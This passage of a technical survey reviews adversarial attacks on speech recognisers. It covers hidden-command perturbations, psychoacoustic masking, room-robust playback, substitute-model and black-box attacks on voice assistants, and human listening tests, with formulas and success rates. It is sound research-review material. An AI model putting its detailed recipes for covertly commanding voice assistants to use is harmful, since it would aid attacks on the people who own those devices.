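The source does not have to be speech. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output sentences from Common Voice using five-second clips of classical music without voices. This took 20,000 rounds, and the mean distortion level was −20 dB. They call this slightly larger than the distortion for speech, but the difference is 11 dB, or a factor of about 3.5 in amplitude. On their web page, a four-second extract from a Bach cello suite transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music". "Hidden Voice Commands" (2016) had raised the question of whether a working command could sound like music. These clips show that it can, at least when the recogniser receives the file directly.

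The attack can also hide speech from a recogniser. Carlini and Wagner could target the empty text, but they got slightly better results by accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces. In each frame, either the blank or the space then has to be more probable than every letter. This was the easiest task, and perturbations below −45 dB were enough to hide any phrase.

| Task | Relative peak level | Share of the recording's peak |
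|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| Speech to another sentence, second stage | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% |
| Speech to 50 characters per second | −18 dB (mean) | 12.6% |
| Music to a sentence | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The result for silence partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to add characters that the original audio didn't contain.

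### Whether listeners would notice

Carlini and Wagner did not run a listening test. They acknowledge that relative peak level may be an imperfect measure, but maintain that people will not notice a small enough perturbation, and they invite readers to listen to samples. Their abstract calls the altered audio over 99.9% similar to the original without defining similarity. The figure would fit the −31 dB result if it compares squared peaks, since −31 dB is a peak ratio of 2.8%, which squared is about 0.08%. But that calculation is not based on hearing.

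The paper also compares 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. That comparison is about the loudness of continuous sounds, which the relative peak level does not measure, so a steady perturbation could be considerably louder than the comparison suggests.

Other evidence suggests that many of the perturbations were audible. The web page describes the difference between an original and an altered clip as subtle but audible to a careful listener. *WaveGuard* describes a perturbation with a peak of 500 on the 16-bit scale as fairly perceptible. At −31 dB, a perturbation reaches 500 whenever the recording peaks above about 17,700, roughly half the available range. Since −31 dB is an average, some of the thousand perturbations were far stronger. Both descriptions are informal judgements, and neither shows what share of listeners would notice the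 change in a given clip. The results establish that a faint signal can control the transcript completely, but not that people would fail to hear it.

### Other recognisers, added noise and playback

The attack requires DeepSpeech's parameters to compute each gradient. Carlini and Wagner expected that others would extend it to black-box settings, and they left open whether a perturbation made for one recogniser would work on another.

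Later tests found that targeted examples seldom transfer to other recognisers. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, made transfer easier by choosing as the target the recogniser's second most likely transcript of the original, which is almost the same as the correct one. Even so, only 6.5% of low-distortion examples and 40% of high-distortion ones worked on other copies of the same recogniser. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a similar finding that targeted examples for DeepSpeech 2 failed to transfer between networks that differed only in the random seed used for training.

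There is some disagreement about why transfer is poor. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the perturbations are fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and that making them more robust may matter more than how similar the two models are. If so, poor transfer is partly a result of the attack's search method, and a different method could improve transfer.

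The perturbations are fragile in other ways. The attack keeps reducing the perturbation until the target sentence scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a slight disturbance can change the transcript back. Carlini and Wagner found that adding random noise to the samples destroyed the effect, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording.

An attacker can prepare for a known disturbance by making the perturbation stronger. To resist noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner optimised the loss over many randomly noisy versions of the audio, which increased the perturbation by about 10 dB. MP3 compression was harder because it rounds values, which leaves no useful gradient. They ran the real compression when computing the loss but ignored its effect when computing the gradient. Individual steps were often wrong, but the errors averaged out over many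 steps, and the perturbation grew by about 15 dB. Added to the first-stage average of −31 dB, these increases would bring the perturbation to about −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3, or 9% and 16% of the recording's peak. The paper gives no success rate or number of clips for either test.

Even altered clips that worked perfectly as files failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, so they posed little threat to a phone or a smart speaker. An attacker with a copy of the recogniser could still use them against a system that accepts uploaded audio. Hidden voice commands and ultrasonic commands already worked through the air, and Carlini and Wagner predicted that small perturbations would too. Later in 2018, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reported six examples that did.

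## Making the perturbation inaudible and able to survive playback

From 2018, researchers tried to make perturbations that listeners would not hear and that would still work when played through a loudspeaker. To hide the perturbations, they used a model of human hearing from MP3 compression. They also simulated loudspeakers and rooms while searching for perturbations that would survive playback. Doing both is difficult because a perturbation usually has to be louder to survive playback.

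### Auditory masking

A limit on relative peak level allows the perturbation to be as loud in a pause as in a loud vowel. A better limit would vary with the sound at each point in the recording.

Auditory masking makes such a limit possible. A loud sound, called the masker, raises the level that another sound of nearby frequency must reach before a person can hear it. This raised level is the masking threshold. MP3 encoders compute these thresholds to find the parts of a recording they can discard. An attacker can use them to find where added sound would go unheard.

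Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, set out the calculation in full. They cut the recording into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measure the power at 1,025 frequencies in each frame. They express the power in decibels, on a scale that puts the strongest component at 96 dB. The calculation for a frame then has three steps:

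1. Find the maskers. A masker is a peak in the spectrum that a person could hear in an otherwise silent room. It must also be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale measures frequency by how the ear separates sounds, and divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 bands.
2. Work out how far the effect of each masker spreads to other frequencies.
3. Convert the effects of all the maskers to power and add them together, along with the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest level a person can hear when nothing else is playing.

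The second step uses this formula for the threshold at a distance of d Bark from the masker:

threshold = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b − s · |d|

P is the masker's level in decibels and b is its position on the Bark scale. The slope s is 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. It is the same towards higher frequencies for maskers up to 40 dB, but falls by 0.37 dB per Bark for each decibel above that.

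For example, a tone at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.5 Bark. At a level of 70 dB, it produces these thresholds:

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 4 dB | 35 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | none | 3 dB | 62 dB |
| 1,165 Hz | 1 Bark above | 3 dB | 46 dB |
| 1,355 Hz | 2 Bark above | 2 dB | 30 dB |

While the tone plays, a perturbation at 1,165 Hz can stay inaudible at more than 100 times the amplitude that would be audible in silence. Masking spreads further towards high frequencies than towards low ones, and further as the masker gets louder.

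The masking thresholds are estimates. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which is cautious because noise-like sounds mask more than tones do. But they have to assume a playback volume, because the file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it.

To use the thresholds in an attack, Qin and colleagues turn them into a loss:

masking loss = average over frequencies of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

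Where the threshold is 46 dB, a perturbation at 50 dB adds 4 to the sum and one at 30 dB adds nothing. The loss therefore penalises only the part of the perturbation that a listener might hear. In practice, the program compares powers instead of decibels, because the logarithm made the gradients unstable.

### Masking in an attack on Kaldi

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had already used hearing thresholds to hide an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular with researchers. Kaldi combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The network estimates which part of which phoneme each frame contains, and a search then finds the most probable words.

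Their attack scales the gradient instead of adding a masking loss. In each round, it multiplies the gradient for every frequency in every frame by a number between 0 and 1. The number is high where the perturbation is well below the hearing threshold and drops to zero where the perturbation reaches the allowed limit. A setting, λ, lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

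The attacker also has to decide which frames should contain which phonemes of the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner faced a similar choice in their second stage. Schönherr and colleagues used forced alignment, a routine in Kaldi that finds the timing at which the target sentence best fits the original recording.

They tested how much each part contributed on 70 recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, with 500 rounds of gradient descent. The word error rate here compares Kaldi's transcript with the target sentence, so a low value means a successful attack.

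| Version of the attack | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the hearing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds, phonemes evenly spaced | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Thresholds with λ = 20 dB | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Thresholds with λ = 20 dB, forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The thresholds made the perturbation less audible but also much less effective. Forced alignment restored some of the effectiveness and reduced the audible noise further. With λ at zero, the word error rate after 500 rounds was 138%, because Kaldi still transcribed many of the original words.

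The attack succeeded more often with more rounds. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds and counted only perfect transcripts. They succeeded in 98 of 100 attacks on speech with λ at 40 dB, and in 91 of 100 attacks on music with λ at zero. The 98% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from a setting that let the perturbation go well above the thresholds. Running 500 rounds on a ten-second clip took under two minutes on an ordinary desktop processor.

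Schönherr and colleagues then ran two listening tests in a soundproof room with headphones. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Nobody picked out the hidden sentence, even when listening to the perturbation on its own.

The second was a MUSHRA test with 30 listeners, three of whom the researchers excluded because they didn't meet the test's standard. It covered speech, music and birdsong, and its low-quality anchor was an altered clip made without hearing thresholds. The clips made with thresholds scored significantly higher than this anchor, but listeners usually rated the originals higher still. The only exception was one birdsong clip, for which they often gave the altered versions about the same score as the original. The tests show that people cannot understand the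 hidden command and that masking improves the sound. They do not support the abstract's claim that the altered signal is "barely distinguishable" from the original, except perhaps for that one clip.

### Masking in an attack on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural recogniser that outputs its transcript one token at a time and has no hidden Markov model. The attacker does not have to assign phonemes to frames, because the loss measures the probability Lingvo gives each token of the target sentence.

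The attack minimises the sum of this recogniser loss and the masking loss:

minimise (recogniser loss) + α · (masking loss)

Using this formula from the start worked badly because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold while also controlling the transcript. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages.

The first stage lasts 1,000 rounds and follows Carlini and Wagner's search, without accounting for masking. The limit on the perturbation's peak starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale and falls by at least 20% after each success.

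The second stage removes the peak limit and adds the masking loss. The perturbation can grow where speech covers it, as long as it shrinks elsewhere. The weight α starts low. Every 20 rounds, the program raises α by a fifth if the attack still works, to make the perturbation less audible. It lowers α by a fifth if Lingvo no longer returns the target, which it checks every 50 rounds. This continues for 4,000 rounds.

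Qin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech. Each clip had a different target sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips exactly as their target sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

Qin and colleagues then measured audibility with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed simple check questions. Each person wore headphones, took part in one of three experiments and answered 20 questions about clips drawn from a set of 100. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked. For comparison, the researchers made a second set of altered clips with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target sentences.

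| Listeners' answers | Carlini and Wagner's method | Qin and colleagues' method | No alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 66% | 23% | 19% |
| Chose the original as the more natural of two clips | 82% | 66% | 50% (guessing) |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 24% | 76% | 85% |

The first row is closest to a real attack, because a victim would not have the original for comparison. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When people could compare the two versions, they did somewhat better than guessing. A listener who heard a difference in a third of the pairs and guessed the rest would choose the original about 67% of the time, so some of the perturbations were probably audible to some people. Listeners also improved by about three percentage points in the second half of the experiment.

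Qin and colleagues also ran the listening test that Carlini and Wagner did not, and it confirmed that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were often audible. They declined to compare their results directly with those of Schönherr and colleagues because Kaldi and Lingvo are too different.

### Between the loudspeaker and the recogniser

The researchers obtained all of these masking results by giving audio files directly to the recogniser. When a file is played aloud, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound before it reaches the recogniser.

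The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others and adds electronic noise. Sound also reaches the microphone by bouncing off the walls, so the microphone records the original followed by many weaker, delayed copies. The microphone adds its own noise and distortion.

Engineers describe the reflections with a room impulse response, which is the recording that a microphone would make of a single sharp click. If h is the impulse response, the recorded signal is approximately

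h ∗ (x + δ) + w

where w is noise and ∗ denotes convolution, an operation that adds up delayed copies of a signal, each scaled by the matching value in h.

Even one reflection can change the perturbation substantially. Suppose the reflection arrives 10 milliseconds after the direct sound, at half its amplitude. A 1,000 Hz component goes through exactly ten cycles in that time, so the reflection reinforces it and raises its amplitude to 1.5 times the original. A 1,050 Hz component goes through ten and a half cycles, so the reflection partly cancels it and halves its amplitude. If the two components started with equal amplitudes, the first is now three times as large as the second.

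Such changes disrupt a perturbation far more than they disrupt ordinary speech, as Qin and colleagues showed with simulated rooms. Lingvo's word error rate on speech without a perturbation rose from 4.47% to 15.42%, which is still usable. The success rate fell from 100% to zero for both the masked adversarial examples and those made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

### Optimising over many rooms

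An attacker who knew the exact impulse response could include it in the search, but the perturbation might fail if someone moved the microphone. Researchers attacking image classifiers had met the same problem with printed pictures, which look different from every angle and under every light. They solved it by averaging the loss over many random changes, as Carlini and Wagner did for added noise. With rooms included, the objective is

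minimise E[ Loss(f(h ∗ (x + δ) + w), y) ] + ε · (size of δ)

E is the average over random rooms h and random noise w, and ε weights the size of the perturbation. In each round, the program draws one or more rooms at random and adjusts δ to work better in them. Adjustments that help in only one room tend to cancel out over many rounds, while those that help in most rooms accumulate.

Yakura and Sakuma applied this approach to DeepSpeech in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They used 615 impulse responses recorded in real rooms, taken from existing databases built for removing echoes from speech. They added random noise and restricted the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz.

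To find out which of these measures mattered, they left out one at a time, using the phrase "hello world". Without the frequency limit or without the noise, no example survived playback. Without the room responses, the attack still worked, but the perturbation had to be more than twice as strong as the music. Including the room responses made the perturbation 13.5 dB quieter for one piece of music and 15.6 dB quieter for another.

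### Tests with real loudspeakers

Yakura and Sakuma hid three short phrases in two four-second clips of music, a Bach cello suite and a song by Owl City. They played each example ten times through a small loudspeaker about half a metre from a microphone in a meeting room. They also broadcast it ten times to a portable radio in the same room. DeepSpeech then transcribed the recordings.

The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio between the music and the perturbation, so a higher value means a quieter perturbation. The last column refers to the examples that worked every time.

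| Music and hidden phrase | Ratio for success in every play | Ratio for success in at least half | Listeners who heard something abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB | 36% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB | 56% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB | 48% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB | 32% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 44% |
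| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 48% |

These perturbations are large; at 0.2 dB, the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. The song needed a smaller perturbation than the cello piece for every phrase, probably because singing already contains speech sounds that the attack can reuse.

The perfect success rate may overstate how reliably the attack works. For each combination of music and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version with a perfect score. A version with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so choosing from many versions can inflate the reported rate. The test also covered only one room, one distance and phrases of two or three words.

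Twenty-five people recruited online listened to each of the six examples. Nobody could write down the hidden phrase, and at most two people per example could pick it from a list of eight. Between a third and just over half heard something abnormal, which they compared to a bad phone connection, fuzzy music or birds in the background. These figures are evidence only that people do not recognise the sound as a command, although Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the examples are "almost unnoticeable". They do not report how many listeners would hear something abnormal in the unaltered music. Some might, since 19% of listeners in Qin and colleagues' study heard noise in clean speech.

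In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had played altered music to Kaldi earlier that year. They argued that the main obstacles in a home or office were loudspeaker noise and microphone distortion. They first tried to measure this noise by playing songs in a quiet room and comparing the recordings with the originals. The resulting examples could work only with the same equipment, so the team used random noise during the search instead. They did not simulate reflections.

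CommanderSong hid two long commands in songs, played the songs in a large meeting room through each of three loudspeakers, 1.5 metres from an iPhone, and gave the phone's recordings to Kaldi. Kaldi correctly transcribed 90% of the words in one command and 96% in the other with the best loudspeaker, and between 60% and 82% with the other two. These rates don't show how often Kaldi transcribed a complete command correctly. One command, "Echo, ask Capital One to make a credit card payment", has ten words, so a rate of 90% could mean that Kaldi got one word wrong every time.

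Perturbations made for playback were much louder. In songs that Yuan and colleagues gave to Kaldi as files, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the song's energy. In songs made for playback, the ratio was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had more than 60% of the song's energy.

In a survey of 204 people, between 15% and 28% heard something abnormal in the versions made for direct input, depending on the type of music. An average of 65% did so for the versions made for playback. Many of these people blamed the loudspeaker or the radio, and none identified a word of the command. A person who hears such a song may therefore notice poor sound quality without suspecting an attack.

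### Combining masking with simulated rooms

Neither playback attack used a masking threshold, so a better model of human hearing might have made the perturbations less audible. Qin and colleagues tried to use masking and also make the perturbation survive playback, but only in simulation.

Their simulator computes the reflections in a rectangular room from its size, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. They generated 1,000 random rooms for the search and another 100 for testing. The attacker did not know the test rooms but knew the range of rooms they were drawn from.

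They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room. They then raised the peak limit by 300 steps on the 16-bit scale and continued until the perturbation worked in ten random rooms at once. These examples succeeded in 63% of the tests in new rooms. Raising the limit by 400 steps instead increased this to 65%.

Finally, they added the masking loss. They could compute the threshold once, from the clean recording, because a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same amount at each frequency. A perturbation that the speech masks at the loudspeaker should therefore stay masked across the room. They could make about 81% of the examples less audible while keeping them working in many rooms, and the success rate was about 50%. From the paper's wording, this rate seems to cover only that 81%, which would put the overall rate nearer 40%.

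Qin and colleagues repeated their listening experiments with these clips:

| Listeners' answers | Resistant to rooms | Resistant to rooms, with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 100% | 83% |
| Correctly identified the original of two clips | 97% | 89% |
| Judged the clip different from the original | 95% | 71% |

Masking helped, but most listeners still heard noise in the clips. Only 6% heard noise in unaltered clips in this round, and the researchers suggest that the obviously noisy examples made the clean clips stand out. No single set of examples was both "imperceptible" and "robust", although the paper's title uses both words. The inaudible examples failed in every simulated room, and the examples that worked in those rooms were usually audible. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their robust examples did not fully work over the air.

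This trade-off exists because the perturbation must be small and placed where louder speech masks it to stay inaudible, but to survive playback in an unknown room it must be strong enough to produce the target sentence even after reflections weaken some of its components. Physical attacks on image classifiers have the same problem, and Qin and colleagues cite results in which printed images needed more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones.

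Szurley and Kolter (2019) found the trade-off less severe. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, they also combined a hearing model with automatically generated room responses. They played their examples through a real loudspeaker in several environments and describe the perturbations as "virtually imperceptible" to listeners. If that holds up, the difficulty comes partly from Qin and colleagues' method and not only from the physics of playback.

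A later attack, cited in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), worked at up to six metres, compared with half a metre and 1.5 metres in the 2018 tests. It worked even with no line of sight between the loudspeaker and the microphone. The 2023 paper's own method aimed to make examples both robust and inaudible, again by sampling room responses at random.

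### Hiding noise that disables a speech denoiser

Masking also works against models that output sound instead of text. Video-calling software uses neural denoisers to remove background noise from speech, and hearing aids may use them in future. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four open-source denoisers turn clear speech into gibberish.

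They needed a loss that measured how well a person could understand the output, and chose STOI, an earlier version of ESTOI. Squared error was simpler but misleading, because delaying speech by a few milliseconds greatly increases it without making the words harder to understand. Attacks could also increase it by getting the denoiser to leave the background noise in.

The researchers also tried optimising against DNSMOS, NISQA and a speech recogniser. These attacks mostly made the denoiser output adversarial noise that fooled the measuring model, so the score fell without a matching loss of intelligibility. Attacks meant to make the denoiser output a different, chosen sentence had a similar problem even with STOI. They scored well, but listeners could barely hear the chosen sentence.

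The hearing limit was stricter than in earlier work. After every round, the program reduced any component of the perturbation that exceeded its threshold, so the final perturbation could not exceed any threshold. Because listeners had detected some of the earlier masked perturbations, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all the thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also accounted for a loud sound's ability to hide quieter sounds shortly before and after it.

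The attack worked on recordings with heavy background noise and on nearly clean ones, with and without echoes. One denoiser, Full-SubNet+, resisted the attack better than the other three, but only because its gradients often grew so large that the calculation failed. An attack that did not use gradients might avoid this problem.

Fifteen audio researchers took part in a listening study of the three more vulnerable models. They understood the altered recordings reasonably well before denoising but almost nothing afterwards. In a second task, they matched a clip to its original or altered version, as in Cisse and colleagues' test, and were right 59% of the time. This was not significantly better than guessing under the experimenters' cautious statistical test, though they acknowledge that other tests might find a difference. The study was too small, with 15 listeners and 12 pairs of clips,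 to rule out that experts sometimes heard the perturbation, but it was hard to hear even for people who work with audio.

Making the perturbation survive playback again made it more audible. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated playback with both computed and recorded room responses, and the attack still worked on the same three models. But they had to relax the hearing limit from 12 dB below the thresholds to 6 dB below, which added a slight crackle to the speech. The simulation was easier for the attacker than Qin and colleagues' version because the attack used the response of the specific room. It also left out effects of real equipment, such as automatic volume control, compression and loudspeaker distortion, any of which could weaken the perturbation.

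## Attacks with limited access, and attacks on newer recognisers

Computing the optimised perturbations in the last two sections required the recogniser's parameters. Google, Amazon and other companies do not publish their recognisers' parameters, so an attacker can only submit audio and read the result. Some services return a transcript with a confidence score, while a voice assistant may reveal only whether it carried out the command. Researchers have also tested black-box methods on open models, ignoring the parameters but still reading the output probabilities, which most commercial services would not reveal.

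### Genetic search

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used random changes instead of gradients to attack a small network that sorts one-second clips into spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". They believed the MFCC step made gradients impractical, although Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through a similar step in a paper from the same month.

Their genetic algorithm works on a population of candidate recordings:

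1. Make many copies of the clip and add faint random noise to some of the samples in each.
2. Submit every copy, and score it by the probability that the network gives to the target word.
3. Pick pairs of copies at random, favouring those with high scores, and mix the samples of each pair to make a new recording.
4. Add a little more random noise to the new recordings and repeat from step 2.

The noise affects only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so a sample can change by at most 255 steps, or 0.8% of the largest possible amplitude. In a quiet clip, a change of that size could still be a large share of the peak amplitude.

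Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn each of 500 clips into nine other commands. Within 500 rounds, 87% of the 4,500 attempts succeeded, and the median attempt took 37 seconds. They asked 23 people to label successful examples. The listeners gave the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. The paper has no comparable figures for unaltered clips, so the added noise may not have caused all of those errors.

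In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues extended the search from single words to phrases. They attacked DeepSpeech and scored each candidate by its CTC loss for the target phrase, computed from the network's outputs.

A long search of this type can stall, because a change that would help only in combination with others disappears before the others arrive. Taori and colleagues therefore let the mutation rate (the chance of changing a given sample) depend on progress:

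new rate = α · old rate + β / |change in the best score|

When the score stops improving, the second term grows and the program makes more changes at once.

Random changes become wasteful near the end, when only a few letters are wrong. Once the transcript is within two character edits of the target, the program estimates gradients instead. It nudges one sample and divides the resulting change in the loss by the size of the nudge. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, and a full gradient would take 80,000 queries, so the program tests only 100 randomly chosen samples per round.

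On 100 Common Voice clips with random two-word targets, 35% of the attacks produced the exact phrase within 3,000 rounds. The paper also reports that the final transcripts were 89.25% similar to their targets, but this figure is based on the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the original transcript. Five errors in a ten-character target would count as 87.5% similarity if the original transcript had 40 characters.

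Taori and colleagues did not run a listening test. The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. If the added noise is unrelated to the speech, even that correlation corresponds to noise with about 12% of the speech's energy, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about 9 dB. The team filtered the noise to keep it above 7 kHz, where they expected people to notice it less.

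### Training a substitute for the hidden model

An attacker can also train a model that behaves like the hidden one and use it to compute gradients. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, used this approach to hide commands in songs, which they played to Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. They also recorded the songs with a phone and sent the recordings to IBM's transcription service.

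They first tried transfer alone, using an improved version of the CommanderSong attack to make examples for an open Kaldi model. This worked for 13 of 50 commands. They then trained a small recogniser to imitate each company's online transcription service, assuming that the company's devices use a similar model.

Copying a whole commercial recogniser would take far too much data, but the attacker only needs the copy to be accurate for a few commands. Chen and colleagues used speech synthesisers to generate ten commands in 14 voices, then varied the speed and added noise. They submitted the clips to the service and kept those that it transcribed correctly with high confidence. This took about 1,500 queries of some 25 seconds each. They trained the copy on the clips they kept and a few hours of public speech recordings.

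The search for a perturbation alternates between the Kaldi model and the substitute, starting each time from the previous result. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Kaldi model captures features common to recognisers and the substitute those specific to the target. In an attack on Amazon's transcription service with the command "clear notification", the service first returned "I don't", then "notification", and finally the full command.

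The attack seems to need both Kaldi and a substitute model trained on responses from Google's service. A substitute trained with 5,100 queries and used alone fooled the service with only one of four commands. Alternating between Kaldi and a second model not trained on Google's responses also succeeded with only one of four.

With both models, the attack worked for 49 of the 50 commands, which is the 98% reported in the paper's abstract. A command counted as successful if at least one recording of it worked at least twice in up to 30 plays. This is lenient, though 38 of the commands worked in more than a third of their plays. The attack on Amazon's online service succeeded for only four of ten commands, but all ten worked on the Echo.

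The perturbations were loud, with average signal-to-noise ratios between 8 and 12 dB. About two-thirds of the people in a listening study heard noise in the songs, and 16% thought someone was talking. Nobody recognised half the words of a command on first hearing. When the songs instead contained an ordinary synthetic voice, mixed in at a level that worked about as often, 43% of listeners did. According to the *Devil's Whisper* web page, the commands become easier to understand once a listener knows what they are. Researchers had found the same with hidden voice commands in 2016.

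An adversarial example that fools a recogniser can also stop working without warning. Seven of the recordings fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019, but none did from July onwards.

### Removing what listeners do not need

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that removes sound from speech. The researchers suspected that recognisers depend on faint components of speech that people ignore. Their imagined attacker is a dissident who wants to stop a government from automatically transcribing phone calls. Any wrong transcript will do, so the attack is untargeted.

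The program splits a recorded word into components, for example by frequency, deletes every component weaker than some threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If the recogniser still gets the word right, the program raises the threshold to delete more; otherwise, it lowers the threshold to preserve quality. Each query halves the remaining search range, so 15 queries are enough.

Abdullah and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 most common English words with two Google models, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech and Sphinx. Every recogniser eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong with no more distortion than an ordinary 2G phone call. They measured distortion as the mean squared difference between waveforms, which is a poor measure of how the change sounds.

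Damaging a single phoneme, about 31 milliseconds of sound, could also cause errors in the words after it, because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. After one such change, Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". The researchers estimate from the similarity of the transcripts that, after one damaged phoneme, Wit would get about seven of the next ten words wrong and Google's standard model about two. Vowels were the easiest target when the program removed frequencies. Many of the altered clips still caused errors after being sent over a mobile phone network.

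The listening evidence is weaker than Abdullah and colleagues suggest. Sixty-one people transcribed a phone conversation in which some parts were altered, with 98% accuracy on the unaltered parts and 90% on the altered ones. The researchers call the difference not significant because its p-value, 0.024, is above their preset threshold of 0.01, but it would be significant under the more common threshold of 0.05. Most people could still follow the conversation, but the attack probably made that harder.

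*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, by Tay, Ng and colleagues, describes an attack that mixes a recording with a reversed copy of itself, without querying any recogniser. When the reversed copy was 10 dB quieter than the original, DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 63%, against 28% for human transcription. The human figure probably comes from a single person, because there were seven types of clip and each of the seven people transcribed 34 clips of one type. People also tolerate background noise better than these recognisers do, and the paper does not test whether ordinary noise would have worked as well.

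### Changing the prosody

The attack in *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) alters the prosody of speech, which covers pitch, rhythm, stress and speed. It uses a speech synthesiser adapted to take a recording, its text and a list of numbers that control the prosody moment by moment. The attacker searches over those numbers. The resulting waveform may differ greatly from the original, so a limit on the size of δ would be meaningless.

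The attacker sees only transcripts, which don't show when a change almost worked. Yu and colleagues therefore score each transcript by how close it is to the target in spelling and in sound. "Back" and "ok" are both two edits away from "book", but "back" sounds more like "book" and should be easier to reach by changing the pronunciation. A genetic algorithm searches for a promising prosody, lengthening or shortening the list of numbers that represents it. A second stage tries small random variations and moves in the direction that improves the score on average.

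The score also includes the audio's NISQA rating, to keep the speech natural. A search that rewards high NISQA ratings could find speech that NISQA overrates, but that does not seem to have happened much. In a listening test, 168 people gave the altered speech a MOS of 3.58 and the originals 3.77, and they transcribed both with few errors. Clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method received 1.89. The test used only four clips of each type, so a different selection could change these averages.

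Yu and colleagues attacked five recognisers, three of them commercial, with 500 recordings and five target phrases for each. They report exact matches in 84.9% of attempts on average, ranging from 79.7% for Sphinx to 90.6% for the Chinese service iFlytek. Many targets kept part of the original sentence, and the attack succeeded more often when the target shared more sounds with the original.

The altered speech also survived playback better than recordings with added noise. At half a metre, 57% of the examples still worked, against 24% for Taori and colleagues' method. At two metres, the figures were 30% and 5%. Yu and colleagues say this is because the altered speech contains no finely tuned noise that a room could disrupt.

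### Comparing the number of queries

A service charges for queries and may notice an unusual number of them, so researchers try to use fewer, and some attacks need none. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) includes an attack that never interacts with its target while building the recording. The paper reports an average success rate of 52% for this attack against five voice assistants, including Siri and Amazon Echo, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.65 dB.

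| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Probability of each command | Not reported | 87%, one chosen word |
| Taori and colleagues | Probability of each character | About 300,000 or 9,620 | 35%, two chosen words |
| Chen and colleagues | Transcript and confidence | About 1,500, plus those made during the search | 98% of commands, at least two working plays |
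| Abdullah and colleagues | Transcript | Up to 15 | At least 85%, any wrong word |
| Yu and colleagues | Transcript | 1,157 on average | 84.9%, a chosen phrase |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | None | 52%, played to voice assistants |

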